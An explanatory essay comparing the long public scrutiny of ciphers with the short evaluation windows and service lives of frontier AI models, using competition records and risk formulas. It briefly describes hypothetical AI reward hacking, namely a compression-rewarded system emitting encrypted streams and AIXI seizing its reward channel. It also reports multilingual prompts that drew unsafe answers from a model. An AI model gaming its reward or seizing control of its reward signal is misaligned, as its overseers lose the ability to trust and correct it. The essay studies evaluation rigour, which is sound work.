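# Years of Scrutiny for Ciphers, Months for Frontier AI Models

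## What is being compared

Cryptography is the study of protecting information from people who want to read it or tamper with it. Its central tool is the cipher, a published procedure for encrypting data with a secret key. "Cipher" is also used loosely to include related designs such as signature schemes, which prove who sent a message, and hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Outside experts usually spend years trying to break a cipher before a standards body adopts it, and it then stays in use for decades.

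Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, stay in use for much less time than ciphers. A developer often replaces one within months, before people outside the company have had long to study it. People trust a cipher largely because years of attacks on it have failed, so it is hard to trust a model on similar grounds.

### Ciphers, breaks and competitions

In a modern cipher, only the key is secret, so people who try to break it usually know the whole procedure. Their work, called cryptanalysis, is to look for a method of defeating the cipher that takes less work than its designers claimed possible. In *Computer Security/Lecture Notes*, a set of university course notes, the baseline for any attack is brute force, which means trying every possible key until one turns the encrypted text into something meaningful. A key of 128 binary digits requires up to 2¹²⁸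 trials.

A break is an attack that shows that a cipher falls short of its stated security level, even if the attack is impractical. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier counts an attack needing 2¹¹⁰ encryptions as a break of a cipher for which brute force needs 2¹²⁸. A machine doing a billion billion encryptions a second would take about 41 million years to carry out that attack, but the attack still needs about 260,000 times fewer encryptions than brute force.

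Cryptanalysts also tend to break ciphers in stages. Many ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and cryptanalysts start on versions with fewer rounds, such as eight of the sixteen in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Schneier observes that most breaks begin this way and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years. Observers can therefore use the record of partial attacks on a cipher to tell how close the best one has come to breaking the full version.

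A designer's own failure to break a cipher is very weak evidence that it is secure. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, told amateur inventors that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and Schneier knew of no way to establish that except to have the best cryptographers spend years trying. He describes a colleague whom an amateur kept pestering with a cipher. Each time the colleague broke it, the amateur patched it. Finally the colleague laid out three envelopes, each holding a different attack, and told the amateur to take one and come back after discovering the other two. The amateur never came back. No doubt he had sincerely found no attack, but that was evidence about his skill as an attacker.

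Ordinary product testing does not show that a cryptographic product is secure, because the product can work perfectly well for its users and still be completely insecure. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, describes a Microsoft protocol for private network connections. Microsoft designed the authentication, hash functions and key generation internally and shipped the protocol in Windows. When Schneier's company examined it, they found serious flaws in all three parts. He estimated that a new algorithm needs five to ten years to earn cryptographers' trust.

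Good cryptanalysts are scarce, however, and they ignore most of what inventors send them. They look at designs by respected colleagues, designs in wide use, and designs likely to yield a publishable result. A public competition is a way to direct their attention. An organiser calls for designs, publishes them, and lets everyone attack them before picking a winner. Entrants also attack each other's designs. Schneier's team, which entered the cipher Twofish in the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), produced attacks on two rival designs.

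The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known of these contests. In describing how it develops standards, NIST (2016) commits to stating precisely and formally what each design is claimed to withstand, and invites reports of weaknesses for as long as a standard is in use. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, says that most people regard competitions as the safest way to choose a cipher, but complains that hardly anyone has systematically studied how much they reduce risk. He lists several winners with serious failings.

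Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Schneier's remark in *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page last updated in 2017, and applies it to proposals for making AI safe. He argues that inventors who tell themselves to look for flaws may still avoid the thoughts that would expose one. His example is a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that a system rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. Such a system could get far more reward by building devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and could then be compressed to almost nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that safety proposals should go to outside experts who are less attached to them.

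Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since a cipher always faces hostile people, while an AI that turns out as intended is not an adversary. Another difference matters more for the question of time. His page mostly discusses written proposals, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that such an agent would gain more by seizing the reward channel than by pleasing its programmers. Because AIXI is a definition, Hay's objection applies to it permanently, much as a break applies permanently to a cipher. Developers today, however, release trained models, which have several parts that can change separately.

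### What makes up a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of producing an AI model. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or sound through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In post-training, the developer shapes the base model's behaviour and skills by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer typically alternates between training and testing until the results meet the specification.

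A checkpoint is a version of a model's weights saved during training, and a developer saves many of them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls them snapshots. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests done before release, and the results come from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. Anthropic also engages outside testers, who may see different versions, some trained against harmful answers and some not. Evidence gathered before a release can therefore concern weights that customers will never use.

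The training method is the procedure that produces models. The developer then builds a system around the finished model, which usually includes safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content filtering and web access.

New product names can reflect very different amounts of change, and sometimes the model is the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair. Part of a system can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic mentions a "prior version" of certain safeguards in the change log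 of the system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A developer can also post-train an existing base model further, which changes the weights without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a common way to keep large models up to date, and report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training. The developer can instead train a new base model, using the old method or a new one. A single release may combine changes to the base model, the post-training, the method and the safeguards.

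The more a system changes, the less of the old evidence still applies. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had measured how often Mythos 5 behaved in misaligned ways, such as deceiving people, and inferred that Fable 5 would score similarly because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but it would help little in judging how well Fable 5's additional filters withstand attack.

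### The argument in outline

With these parts separated, the case for worrying about short-lived models runs as follows.

1. Scrutiny accumulates only while its object stays the same.
2. A cipher's specification is fixed on publication, so every attack that anyone tries adds to one record.
3. A model's developer replaces its weights, often within months.
4. Each new model therefore starts with little or no record, unless evidence about earlier models carries over to it.

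The first step needs to distinguish a cipher's specification from its implementation and use. Many AES programs speed up the cipher by looking up stored values at positions that depend on secret data. Participants in the AES process considered such lookups safe from timing attacks, which recover secrets from how long an operation takes. Bernstein notes that they were wrong and that the mistake still causes security problems, although the specification has not changed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, recalls a starker case. Cryptographers had spent about two decades on the mathematics, but when Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedure.

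The same holds for models. Gaikwad gave 75 harmful prompts to a small open model from Meta, which returned no unsafe answers in English. In five other languages, the same prompts drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. The translation and grading were automatic and the samples were small, so the exact rate means little, but the English result did not show that the model was safe in other languages.

There is less to argue about in the second step, since anyone who alters a cipher has made a new cipher. But knowing how to attack the old design can still help cryptographers attack the new one. After an attack on a cipher called LOKI-89, its designers produced a revised version, LOKI-91, and Schneier lists a later paper that applies a single technique, linear cryptanalysis, to both.

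The argument therefore depends mostly on the "unless" in step four, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose researchers study each model for six months, and a fraction *c* of what they have learned still holds for its successor. The record behind the latest model, counted in months of study, then approaches 6/(1 − *c*) as more models are released. With no carry-over, it stays at six months. If half carries over, the limit is twelve months. If nine tenths does, the limit is sixty, although the developer would have to release ten such models, over five years, for the record to reach 39. Real carry-over will not be a single fraction, because a weakness might persist where a good habit does not, and a month spent on a broken test is worth less than a month spent on a good one. But the calculation shows that modest carry-over adds little to the record, and that a record as long as a cipher's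 requires successive models to resemble each other very closely in whatever respect the testers care about.

### Three lengths of time

"Years for ciphers, months for models" merges three quantities that need to stay apart.

The scrutiny period is the time between a design's publication and its adoption, when outsiders can attack it and nobody yet depends on it. The nearest counterpart for a model is the evaluation window, the time testers have before release or use. The service life is how long the design or model stays in use afterwards. Comparing a cipher's years of scrutiny before adoption with a model's months in service would confuse these two periods. Service life also matters to the record, since outsiders keep attacking ciphers after adoption and probing models after release, so a long-serving cipher has been through both periods.

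Replacement time is how long it takes to get a failed design out of use and something better into its place. This can be very slow for ciphers. DES, which became a US standard in 1977, had keys and data blocks short enough for attackers to exploit, and by Bernstein's account repeated denials of the danger helped delay stronger ciphers for decades. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access far sooner. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of a US export-control directive. But customers still need something to move to after a model is withdrawn, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

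The longer a design takes to replace, the more scrutiny it needs before adoption. If a mistake will take decades to undo, years of delay are worthwhile. A developer can fairly argue that a model it can withdraw in a day, and will retire within the year anyway, does not need as much scrutiny as a cipher. This argument holds for faults confined to one set of weights, provided someone notices them before they do serious harm. It is much weaker for faults that come from the base model or the training method, because the replacement may inherit them. A series of short-lived models could then carry the same flaw for as long as DES carried its short key.

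Two questions follow. The first is how large the gap is when scrutiny periods are compared with evaluation windows and service lives with service lives. The second is whether scrutiny can apply to something that lasts longer than a single model, such as a training method or a model family (models from one developer that share a base model, method or design). Cryptography has a precedent for this, since new products can reuse ciphers that have already been scrutinized. Schneier reported that his company could review a simple product in a couple of days if it used existing algorithms and protocols, but that a week was barely enough to get started if it used new algorithms.

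## How long ciphers were studied and how long they lasted

Most of the evidence about scrutiny periods comes from public competitions, because their dates are on record. Bernstein describes seven held since the 1970s. In most of them, a committee narrowed the entries in rounds. NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), ran five. ECRYPT, a European research network, ran eSTREAM, and Bernstein organised CAESAR with a committee of cryptographers from universities and industry.

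The contests covered different kinds of design. DES and AES are block ciphers, which encrypt data in pieces of a fixed size. eSTREAM was for stream ciphers, which encrypt a continuous flow of data. SHA-3 is a hash function, and CAESAR was for ciphers that also detect tampering. NIST's lightweight contest was for designs that run on devices with very little computing power. Its post-quantum contest was for public-key designs that had to withstand attack by a quantum computer. Public-key designs let strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures.

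| Contest | Announced | Entries due | Candidates by round | Selection | Months from deadline to selection | Standard published | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1973 | 1974 | 1 → 1 | 1976 | 26 | 1977 | Withdrawn in 2005 |
| AES | January 1997 | June 1998 | 15 → 5 → 1 | October 2000 | 28 | November 2001 | In force |
| eSTREAM | November 2004 | April 2005 | 34 → 27 → 16 → 8 | April 2008 | 36 | None | Portfolio cut to seven in September 2008 |
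| SHA-3 | January 2007 | October 2008 | 51 → 14 → 5 → 1 | October 2012 | 48 | August 2015 | In force |
| CAESAR | January 2013 | March 2014 | 56 → 29 → 15 → 7 → 6 | February 2019 | 59 | None of its own | One of the six, Ascon, became NIST's lightweight standard |
| NIST post-quantum | 2016 | November 2017 | 69 → 26 → 15 → 4, with 4 more kept for study | July 2022 | 55 | August 2024 (three standards) | In force; a backup for key exchange is unfinished |
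| NIST lightweight | August 2016 | February 2019 | 56 → 32 → 10 → 1 | February 2023 | 48 | August 2025 | In force |

DES had a single candidate because NBS disallowed most of what it received. The survivor came from IBM.

### Testing the five-to-ten-year estimate

Schneier made his estimate of five to ten years in 1999, in the middle of the AES contest. Whether the record supports it depends on which start and end dates we choose.

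No contest took five years from the submission deadline to the selection. AES took 28 months, less than half of Schneier's minimum. CAESAR came closest. Bernstein had planned four years of analysis, but submitters and cryptanalysts kept asking for more time, and the timeline in Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR* (2019) ends in month 59.

The estimate is much more accurate if we count from the announcement of a contest to the publication of a standard. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency announced the AES effort on 2 January 1997 and published the standard on 26 November 2001, a little over 58 months later. NIST dates its post-quantum process from a 2016 call for proposals, and its *PQC Standardization Process* (2017) gives 13 August 2024 as the date of the first three standards, about eight years later. SHA-3 took more than eight and a half years, and the lightweight standard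 took nine. But this count overstates how long the designs were studied, because it includes the time before anyone had submitted a design to attack, which was 17 months for AES and 30 for the lightweight contest.

The fairest measure of a scrutiny period is probably the time from the submission deadline to the published standard. By that measure, DES had under three years, AES had 41 months, and SHA-3, the post-quantum standards and the lightweight standard each had between six and a half and seven years. The estimate therefore fits NIST's later practice fairly well, but not the two ciphers that the world relied on most. AES had already been a standard for 19 months in June 2003, five years after its submission deadline, so if Schneier was right about trust, AES earned some of that trust while in use.

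Some designs were older than the contest they won. Ascon's designers entered it in CAESAR in March 2014. NIST published its version eleven years later, after cryptographers had examined the design in two competitions.

The type of mathematics involved helps explain why the post-quantum contest moved slowly. In *You Can't Rush Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards*, Schneier answers a complaint that NIST was dawdling. He cites a remark by Ian Cassels, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, that cryptography mixes mathematics with muddle, and that without the muddle an attacker can use the mathematics against you. The designer of a block cipher can add muddle by adding more rounds of scrambling, but a public-key design needs a clean mathematical structure to work at all, so one mathematical advance may break it. Schneier thinks cryptographers were lucky with RSA, the best-known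 older public-key design, because the problem it relies on, factoring large numbers, turned out to be robustly difficult. They have studied the newer problems far less.

### How much work went into the months

Calendar time is a poor measure of effort. During the AES contest, experts from NESSIE, a European project evaluating its own set of ciphers, complained that the work spent on the security of the five finalists "has been very limited". They compared it with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES in the 1970s.

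The number of papers and comments makes the complaint plausible. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, count 37 papers submitted to the final AES conference and 136 further sets of comments during the nine months of the last round. If each paper took one person four months, which is a generous assumption, the papers represent about twelve person-years of work, or two and a half for each finalist. Not all of that work went into attacks, because NIST had also invited comments on patents and implementation. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the designers' own analysis and everything from the first round, but it would have to be too low by a factor of seven for any one finalist to match DES.

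IBM's team had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique that traces how small differences between two inputs spread through a cipher, and had designed DES to resist it. When outside researchers later published the technique, it was less effective against DES than against many of its variants. This somewhat qualifies the rule that designers' own failed attacks count for little, because a large, expert team inside a company can find things that outsiders take years to rediscover.

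However, the best-known weakness of DES was clear from the start. Its key was only 56 bits long, so a well-funded attacker could try every key. According to an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a longer key in 1976. Scrutiny had therefore found the fault in time, but NBS approved the standard anyway.

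### Failures that came late

Other faults did escape notice until after a design had been chosen, or widely deployed, or both.

The quickest reversal came in eSTREAM. Its committee published eight ciphers in April 2008 and warned that all of them were relatively immature. *The eSTREAM Portfolio (rev. 1)* (Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues, 2008) records that the committee removed one of them, F-FCSR-H v2, on 8 September. Hell and Johansson had broken it, and their paper, *Breaking the F-FCSR-H stream cipher in real time* (2008), describes an attack that needs a few megabytes of the cipher's output and takes seconds on a single PC. A lack of attention seems a better explanation for the delay than a lack of skill, since Thomas Johansson sat on the committee that had picked the cipher. In the second phase, the organisers had marked ten of the 27 remaining entries as the ones they most wanted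 people to attack, and F-FCSR was not among them. It had been public for three years, but perhaps had not been studied much.

SIKE, an entry in the post-quantum contest, was studied for far longer. It was built on SIDH, a 2011 method that lets two parties agree on a key using maps between elliptic curves. Cloudflare and Google tried SIKE in a large experiment, and an advertisement for it said "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round and praised its small keys. Two groups independently broke it that summer. Breaking the largest version, which was supposed to take 2²⁵⁶ operations, took 11 seconds.

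One can count SIKE as a success for the process, since NIST had not yet standardised it. But a rule that required only ten years of public exposure before adoption would have let it through, despite earlier warnings from experts. The break was also quite specific, since the same attacks do not seem to work against an older system that uses the same kind of maps.

A public record of failed attacks includes only the attackers who publish, and attackers who didn't publish may have been ahead of them on MD5. MD5 is a hash function from 1992, and its designer conjectured that finding a collision, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint, would take 2⁶⁴ operations. Cryptanalysts raised alarms, but nobody publicly refuted the conjecture for 12 years. Other researchers then extended the attack that refuted it until they could forge the certificates by which a web browser recognises a genuine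 site. In 2012 researchers announced that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010. Flame used a variant of the attack that was new to the public, and the researchers who analysed it thought it reasonable to suppose that this variant was developed before the published version.

Timing attacks on AES also came late. Bernstein demonstrated one in 2005, seven years after the deadline for submitting Rijndael, the design that became AES.

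Designers can partly make up for a short scrutiny period by adding more rounds than seem necessary. Serpent, the AES runner-up, had 32 rounds, though one of its designers thought 17 might be enough. The same designer estimated 8 for Rijndael, which had 10. NIST described Serpent's security margin as high and Rijndael's as adequate, and chose Rijndael, which was faster in software. A larger margin would have given some protection against an unexpected mathematical attack, but none against timing attacks, which work regardless of the number of rounds.

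### How long designs stayed in use

Ciphers tend to stay in use for a long time once adopted. In 1977, NBS expected DES to be satisfactory for ten to fifteen years, but NIST did not withdraw it until 2005. Other designs have similar or longer lifetimes, going by their official dates.

| Design | Start | Official retirement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | US standard, 1977 | NIST withdrew it in 2005 | 28 |
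| Triple DES | US standard, 1999 | NIST disallowed it for new encryption after 2023 | 24 |
| SHA-1 | US standard, 1995 | NIST's phase-out ends on 31 December 2030 | 35 |
| RSA | Published, 1978 | NIST deprecates it after 2030 and disallows it after 2035 | 57 |
| AES | US standard, 2001 | No date set | 25 so far |

Triple DES runs DES three times with separate keys, which fixes the short key but makes it slower. Nechvatal and colleagues expected in 2001 that it would stay approved "for the foreseeable future", and NIST counted on it as one of the fallbacks if AES failed. NIST's 2019 guidance on retiring algorithms set the 2023 limit on its use.

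The RSA dates come from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for replacing the public-key designs that a large quantum computer could break. People may keep using a deprecated algorithm at their own risk. Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that deprecation covers every approved key size, so longer RSA keys are not exempt. NIST is retiring RSA even though, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could carry out the attack.

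A long service life reflects both how well a design held up and how hard it was to get rid of, so these service lives should not be read as measures of strength. Difficulty of removal accounts for several of the years that SHA-1 and DES stayed in use. NIST barred SHA-1 from new digital signatures after 2013, and researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, yet NIST gave the remaining uses until the end of 2030. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that recovered a DES key in less than three days, but DES remained a standard for another seven years.

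### Why slow replacement justifies slow adoption

NIST estimates that putting the post-quantum algorithms into technology already in use could take 10 to 20 years. Network protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications all need changing, and some have to wait for others. According to an article that Schneier quotes, a manufacturer needs four to six years to turn a new standard into a chip, and additional time to get the chip validated.

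Governments are trying to go faster. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST's view that the dates "leave little margin". In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it reviewed. In December NIST (2026) called for organisations to speed up their plans again.

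An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a way to read it turns up, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A cipher therefore has to hold even after people stop using it. If replacing it takes *M* years and its messages must stay secret for *S* years, the old cipher has to survive for *M* + *S* years from the start of the replacement, because the last message under it is sent at the end of the migration. If migration takes 15 years and the secrets last 20, that is 35 years. Signatures are less exposed, because a forger generally needs to be able to break the scheme while people still accept the signature.

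A few more years of study before adoption is a short delay compared with periods like these. At an NBS workshop in 1976, representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola objected to a longer DES key because it might delay manufacturing by one to two years. The standard then lasted 28 years. Bernstein doubts they were right about the delay, but even if they were, it would have been short compared with the decades in which people had to use the shorter key.

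A ready substitute would make a mistake less damaging, but organisers have been reluctant to provide one. At the last AES conference, the great majority of attendees wanted a single winner, mainly because each extra algorithm adds expense and makes products less compatible. The post-quantum effort does include a backup for key exchange, HQC, which NIST selected in March 2025. It was still unfinished when Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) appeared in early December. The delay matters more because the main standards for key exchange and signatures both rely on lattice problems, so a single advance could weaken both.

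Schneier expects that whatever NIST picks "will get broken sooner than we all want", so he wants engineers to build systems that can easily swap one algorithm for another, a property called cryptographic agility. If they managed it, *M* would shrink and the case for long scrutiny before adoption would weaken. Some of that case would remain, because *S* would be unchanged and a software update can't re-encrypt a copy of a message that an eavesdropper already holds.

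A frontier model that runs on its developer's own computers already has nearly all the agility Schneier asks for. One could therefore object that its developer need not wait as long as cryptographers, who will be stuck with their choice. The eSTREAM episode gives this objection some support. When F-FCSR failed, the committee removed it from the list. The committee had told people that the designs were immature and had left others to decide when any of them was ready for use, so the mistake probably did very little harm.

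Withdrawing a model stops further harm but does not undo harm already done. Someone who obtained workable weapon instructions from a model still has them after the developer shuts it off, and an attacker who stole files with a model's help still has the files. Faulty code that a model wrote keeps running in other people's products until somebody finds it. These harms are like recorded traffic in that *M* is close to zero and *S* may be very long.

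The developer also has to notice a fault before acting on it, so the total exposure is the time taken to notice the fault plus the time taken to withdraw the model. Being able to withdraw a model in a day shortens only the second part. The Flame malware exploited MD5 for at least two years before anyone announced it, and a one-day replacement for MD5 would not have helped its victims in that time. The objection is therefore strong for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, such as wrong answers that users soon report, but weak for faults that are rare, that someone has an interest in hiding, or that can do permanent damage the first time they take effect. How much study a model needs before release depends less on how many months it will be in service than on the worst thing it could do before anyone noticed.

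## What a period without a break proves

Several designs in the last section failed after years of study, so a period without a break reduces the chance of a hidden flaw but doesn't eliminate it. Bernstein gives a simple way to calculate the remaining chance.

He treats a new cryptographic proposal as a random draw, and writes *p*(*M*) for the probability that someone publishes a break of it within *M* months. (*M* now counts months of exposure, where in the last section it was the time needed to replace a cipher.) As *M* grows, *p*(*M*) rises towards a limit, *p*(∞), the probability that someone ever publishes a break. After *M* months there are three possibilities:

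- Someone has published a break, with probability *p*(*M*).
- The proposal is breakable but nobody has published a break, with probability *p*(∞) − *p*(*M*).
- The proposal is secure, with probability 1 − *p*(∞).

Now suppose a standards body throws out every proposal with a published break and picks a winner at random from the rest. A proposal survives with probability 1 − *p*(*M*), so the chance that the winner is breakable is

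(*p*(∞) − *p*(*M*)) / (1 − *p*(*M*)).

For simplicity, Bernstein assumes that breaking one proposal does not change the chance that another will be broken. He also assumes that the public eventually finds every attack a real attacker would find and that competitions do not encourage weak entries, and he calls both of these assumptions optimistic.

The values of *p* have to be estimated from past ciphers. Cryptanalysts publicly broke five of the 15 AES submissions within a year, which gives *p*(12) ≈ 1/3. Fifteen submissions are a very small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and Bernstein says a much larger data set should replace it.

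Bernstein illustrates the formula with invented numbers. Of 1,000 proposals, cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months and another 10 between 36 and 180 months, so *p*(36) = 0.10 and *p*(180) = 0.11. At least 10 of the 900 proposals that survive the first 36 months are therefore breakable, which gives a random survivor at least a 10/900 chance, or about 1.1%, of being breakable. Cryptographers worry about a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance that a user picks a weak key, and he asks why they do not worry more about a 1% chance that the whole cipher is weak.

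### Real failure rates

The real figures look much worse. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed the 69 submissions to NIST's post-quantum contest. He counted a submission as broken if a known attack on its smallest version took less work than breaking AES with a 128-bit key, and he counted doubtful cases as unbroken. Cryptanalysts broke 21 in the first round, which lasted a little over a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 by November 2023. In the formula, *p* was about 0.30 at the end of the round and 0.48 by 2023, so at least a quarter of the submissions that survived the round were breakable. That is more than twenty times the invented figure, though part of the difference comes from the shorter period of study.

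The submissions NIST chose did worse than the survivors as a whole. NIST advanced 28 of the original submissions to the second round, and cryptanalysts later broke 10 of them. They broke only two of the 20 survivors that NIST passed over. If breaks were independent, a random selection would do this badly less than 1% of the time. One possible explanation is that NIST favoured fast designs, and that these tend to be weaker. Another is that cryptanalysts paid more attention to the designs NIST picked.

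But the breaks were not independent. A single paper broke four designs that relied on similar mathematics, and eight of the 12 later breaks came from three papers. This weakens the case against NIST's judgement and shows that counting broken designs can exaggerate the number of separate failures.

The formula also depends heavily on *p*(∞), which nobody can observe. Bernstein mentions a rival model in which every cryptosystem can be broken given a long enough search. Then *p*(∞) = 1, and the formula gives 1 however long a design has survived. He objects that this model is hard to test, since its supporters can always say that nobody has spent long enough on an unbroken design. Under this model, a clean record would be evidence of how much work a break takes, but not evidence that the design is secure.

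### Shortening the window to three months

Bernstein's invented numbers can also illustrate what happens when the period of study is much shorter. The calculations below do not estimate the flaw rate of AI models.

Suppose outsiders have three months to examine each design, and the breaks in the first 36 months arrive evenly. Then *p*(3) = 0.10 × 3/36 ≈ 0.0083. If *p*(∞) is 0.11, the chance that a design unbroken after three months is breakable is (0.11 − 0.0083)/(1 − 0.0083), or about 10.3%. The chance was 11% before anyone examined the design, so three months without a break is almost no evidence that it is secure.

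Breaks may be more frequent early on, because attackers try the easy things first. Of the 33 known breaks in the post-quantum contest, 21 came in the first round. If half of the breaks in the first 36 months came in the first three, *p*(3) would be 0.05 and the survivor's risk would be 6.3%. Attackers would therefore find more of the obvious mistakes in a short window than the even rate suggests, but most of the risk would remain.

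Suppose a developer releases a new model every quarter for three years, and each one goes three months without a break. The remaining risk depends on whether the twelve models have separate flaws or share one.

If each of the twelve releases independently has a 10.3% chance of being breakable, the chance that at least one is breakable is 1 − (1 − 0.103)¹², or about 73%.

If either all twelve have the flaw or none do, an attack on any one of them tests them all. The family then counts as one object that has survived 36 months of study, and the chance that it is breakable is 1.1%.

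Most real families would fall in between. Suppose the parts that all twelve releases share have a 5.5% chance of containing a flaw, each release's new parts have a separate 5.5% chance, and breaks arrive at the same pace as before.

| Where the flaws are | Chance that the latest release is breakable | Chance that at least one of the twelve is |
|---|---|---|
| All in new parts | 10.3% | 73% |
| Half in new parts, half in shared parts | 5.6% | 47% |
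| All in shared parts | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the middle case, almost all the remaining risk comes from the new parts, which nobody has studied for more than three months. Which row applies therefore depends on carry-over.

Sharing does not make the first release safer. After its three months, it has a 10.3% chance of being breakable in either extreme case, and a shared flaw would also affect all eleven successors. The advantage of sharing is that attackers have three years to find the flaw, and one discovery is enough to warn everybody. The 1.1% applies only to a family that has gone unbroken for those three years.

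*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a similar accumulation of risk in AI systems that analyse data, for example to decide whether two drug products deliver their active substance in the same way. Developers keep updating these systems, and each update might raise the false positive rate. If every proposed update is bad and each independently passes validation with probability *η*, the chance that at least one of *G* updates passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G*. With *η* at 5%, this chance exceeds one half at the fourteenth update.

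Their remedy is to make the test stricter with each update. The chance of error allowed for update number *r* shrinks in proportion to 1/*r*², so the total stays below a fixed limit however many updates there are. In two experiments with a 5% target, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% when developers deployed updates unchecked, but stayed at or below 4.5% with the method. It needs little extra testing, because the number of test cases grows only with the logarithm of *r*. However, the method relies on simulating as many fresh cases as necessary, with the right answers known in advance. Outsiders looking for an unknown kind of flaw cannot generate such cases, and a developer who gives every release the same three months is not making the test stricter.

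### Learning about a process from its products

The 73% figure assumes the flaw rate is known. If it is unknown, we can learn something even from independent releases, because each clean record is evidence about the process that produced them all. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) models this mathematically for software such as a nuclear reactor's shut-down system. The builder of such a system might ask a regulator to trust it because the builder's earlier systems worked.

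They call a program perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. A development process produces a perfect program with some unknown probability *θ*. In the simplest version of the model, every imperfect program has the same probability *π* of failing each time someone calls on it, which engineers call a demand. A program can get through *n* demands without failing because it is perfect, or because it is imperfect and lucky. The probability that *k* programs all get through is

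[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *π*)^*n*]^*k*.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability using evidence, then gives a new belief about *θ*. The theorem requires an initial belief, and experts can rarely give a complete one. Zhao and colleagues ask them for only one or two statements, such as "I have 5% doubt that *θ* is at least 0.9", and use the most pessimistic initial belief that fits those statements.

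In the examples below, the expert starts with 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, and 10% doubt that it does so at least 99% of the time. The last column gives the remaining doubt about the 90% claim.

| Earlier programs | Demands each, all without failure | Chance that an imperfect program fails on one demand | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.05% |
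| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.96% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.29% |

If flaws show up once in a thousand demands, 10,000 demands will expose almost any of them, so testing the same ten programs a hundred times longer makes no visible difference. Adding 40 programs helps a great deal. But if a flaw shows up only once in a million demands, ten clean records of 10,000 demands each are almost no evidence that the programs are free of such flaws.

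Even the best of these results offers limited reassurance, because someone certain that a process produces flawless programs 90% of the time must still allow for a one-in-ten chance that the next program is flawed. Doubt about the 99% claim falls much more slowly, from 10% to 5.3% after 50 programs with 10,000 demands each.

The fuller version of the model drops the assumption that all flaws are equally visible. Instead, Zhao and colleagues introduce *R*, the probability that a program from the process is imperfect but passes all its tests. *R* corresponds to Bernstein's *p*(∞) − *p*(*M*), the share of proposals that are breakable but unbroken, and *θ* corresponds to 1 − *p*(∞).

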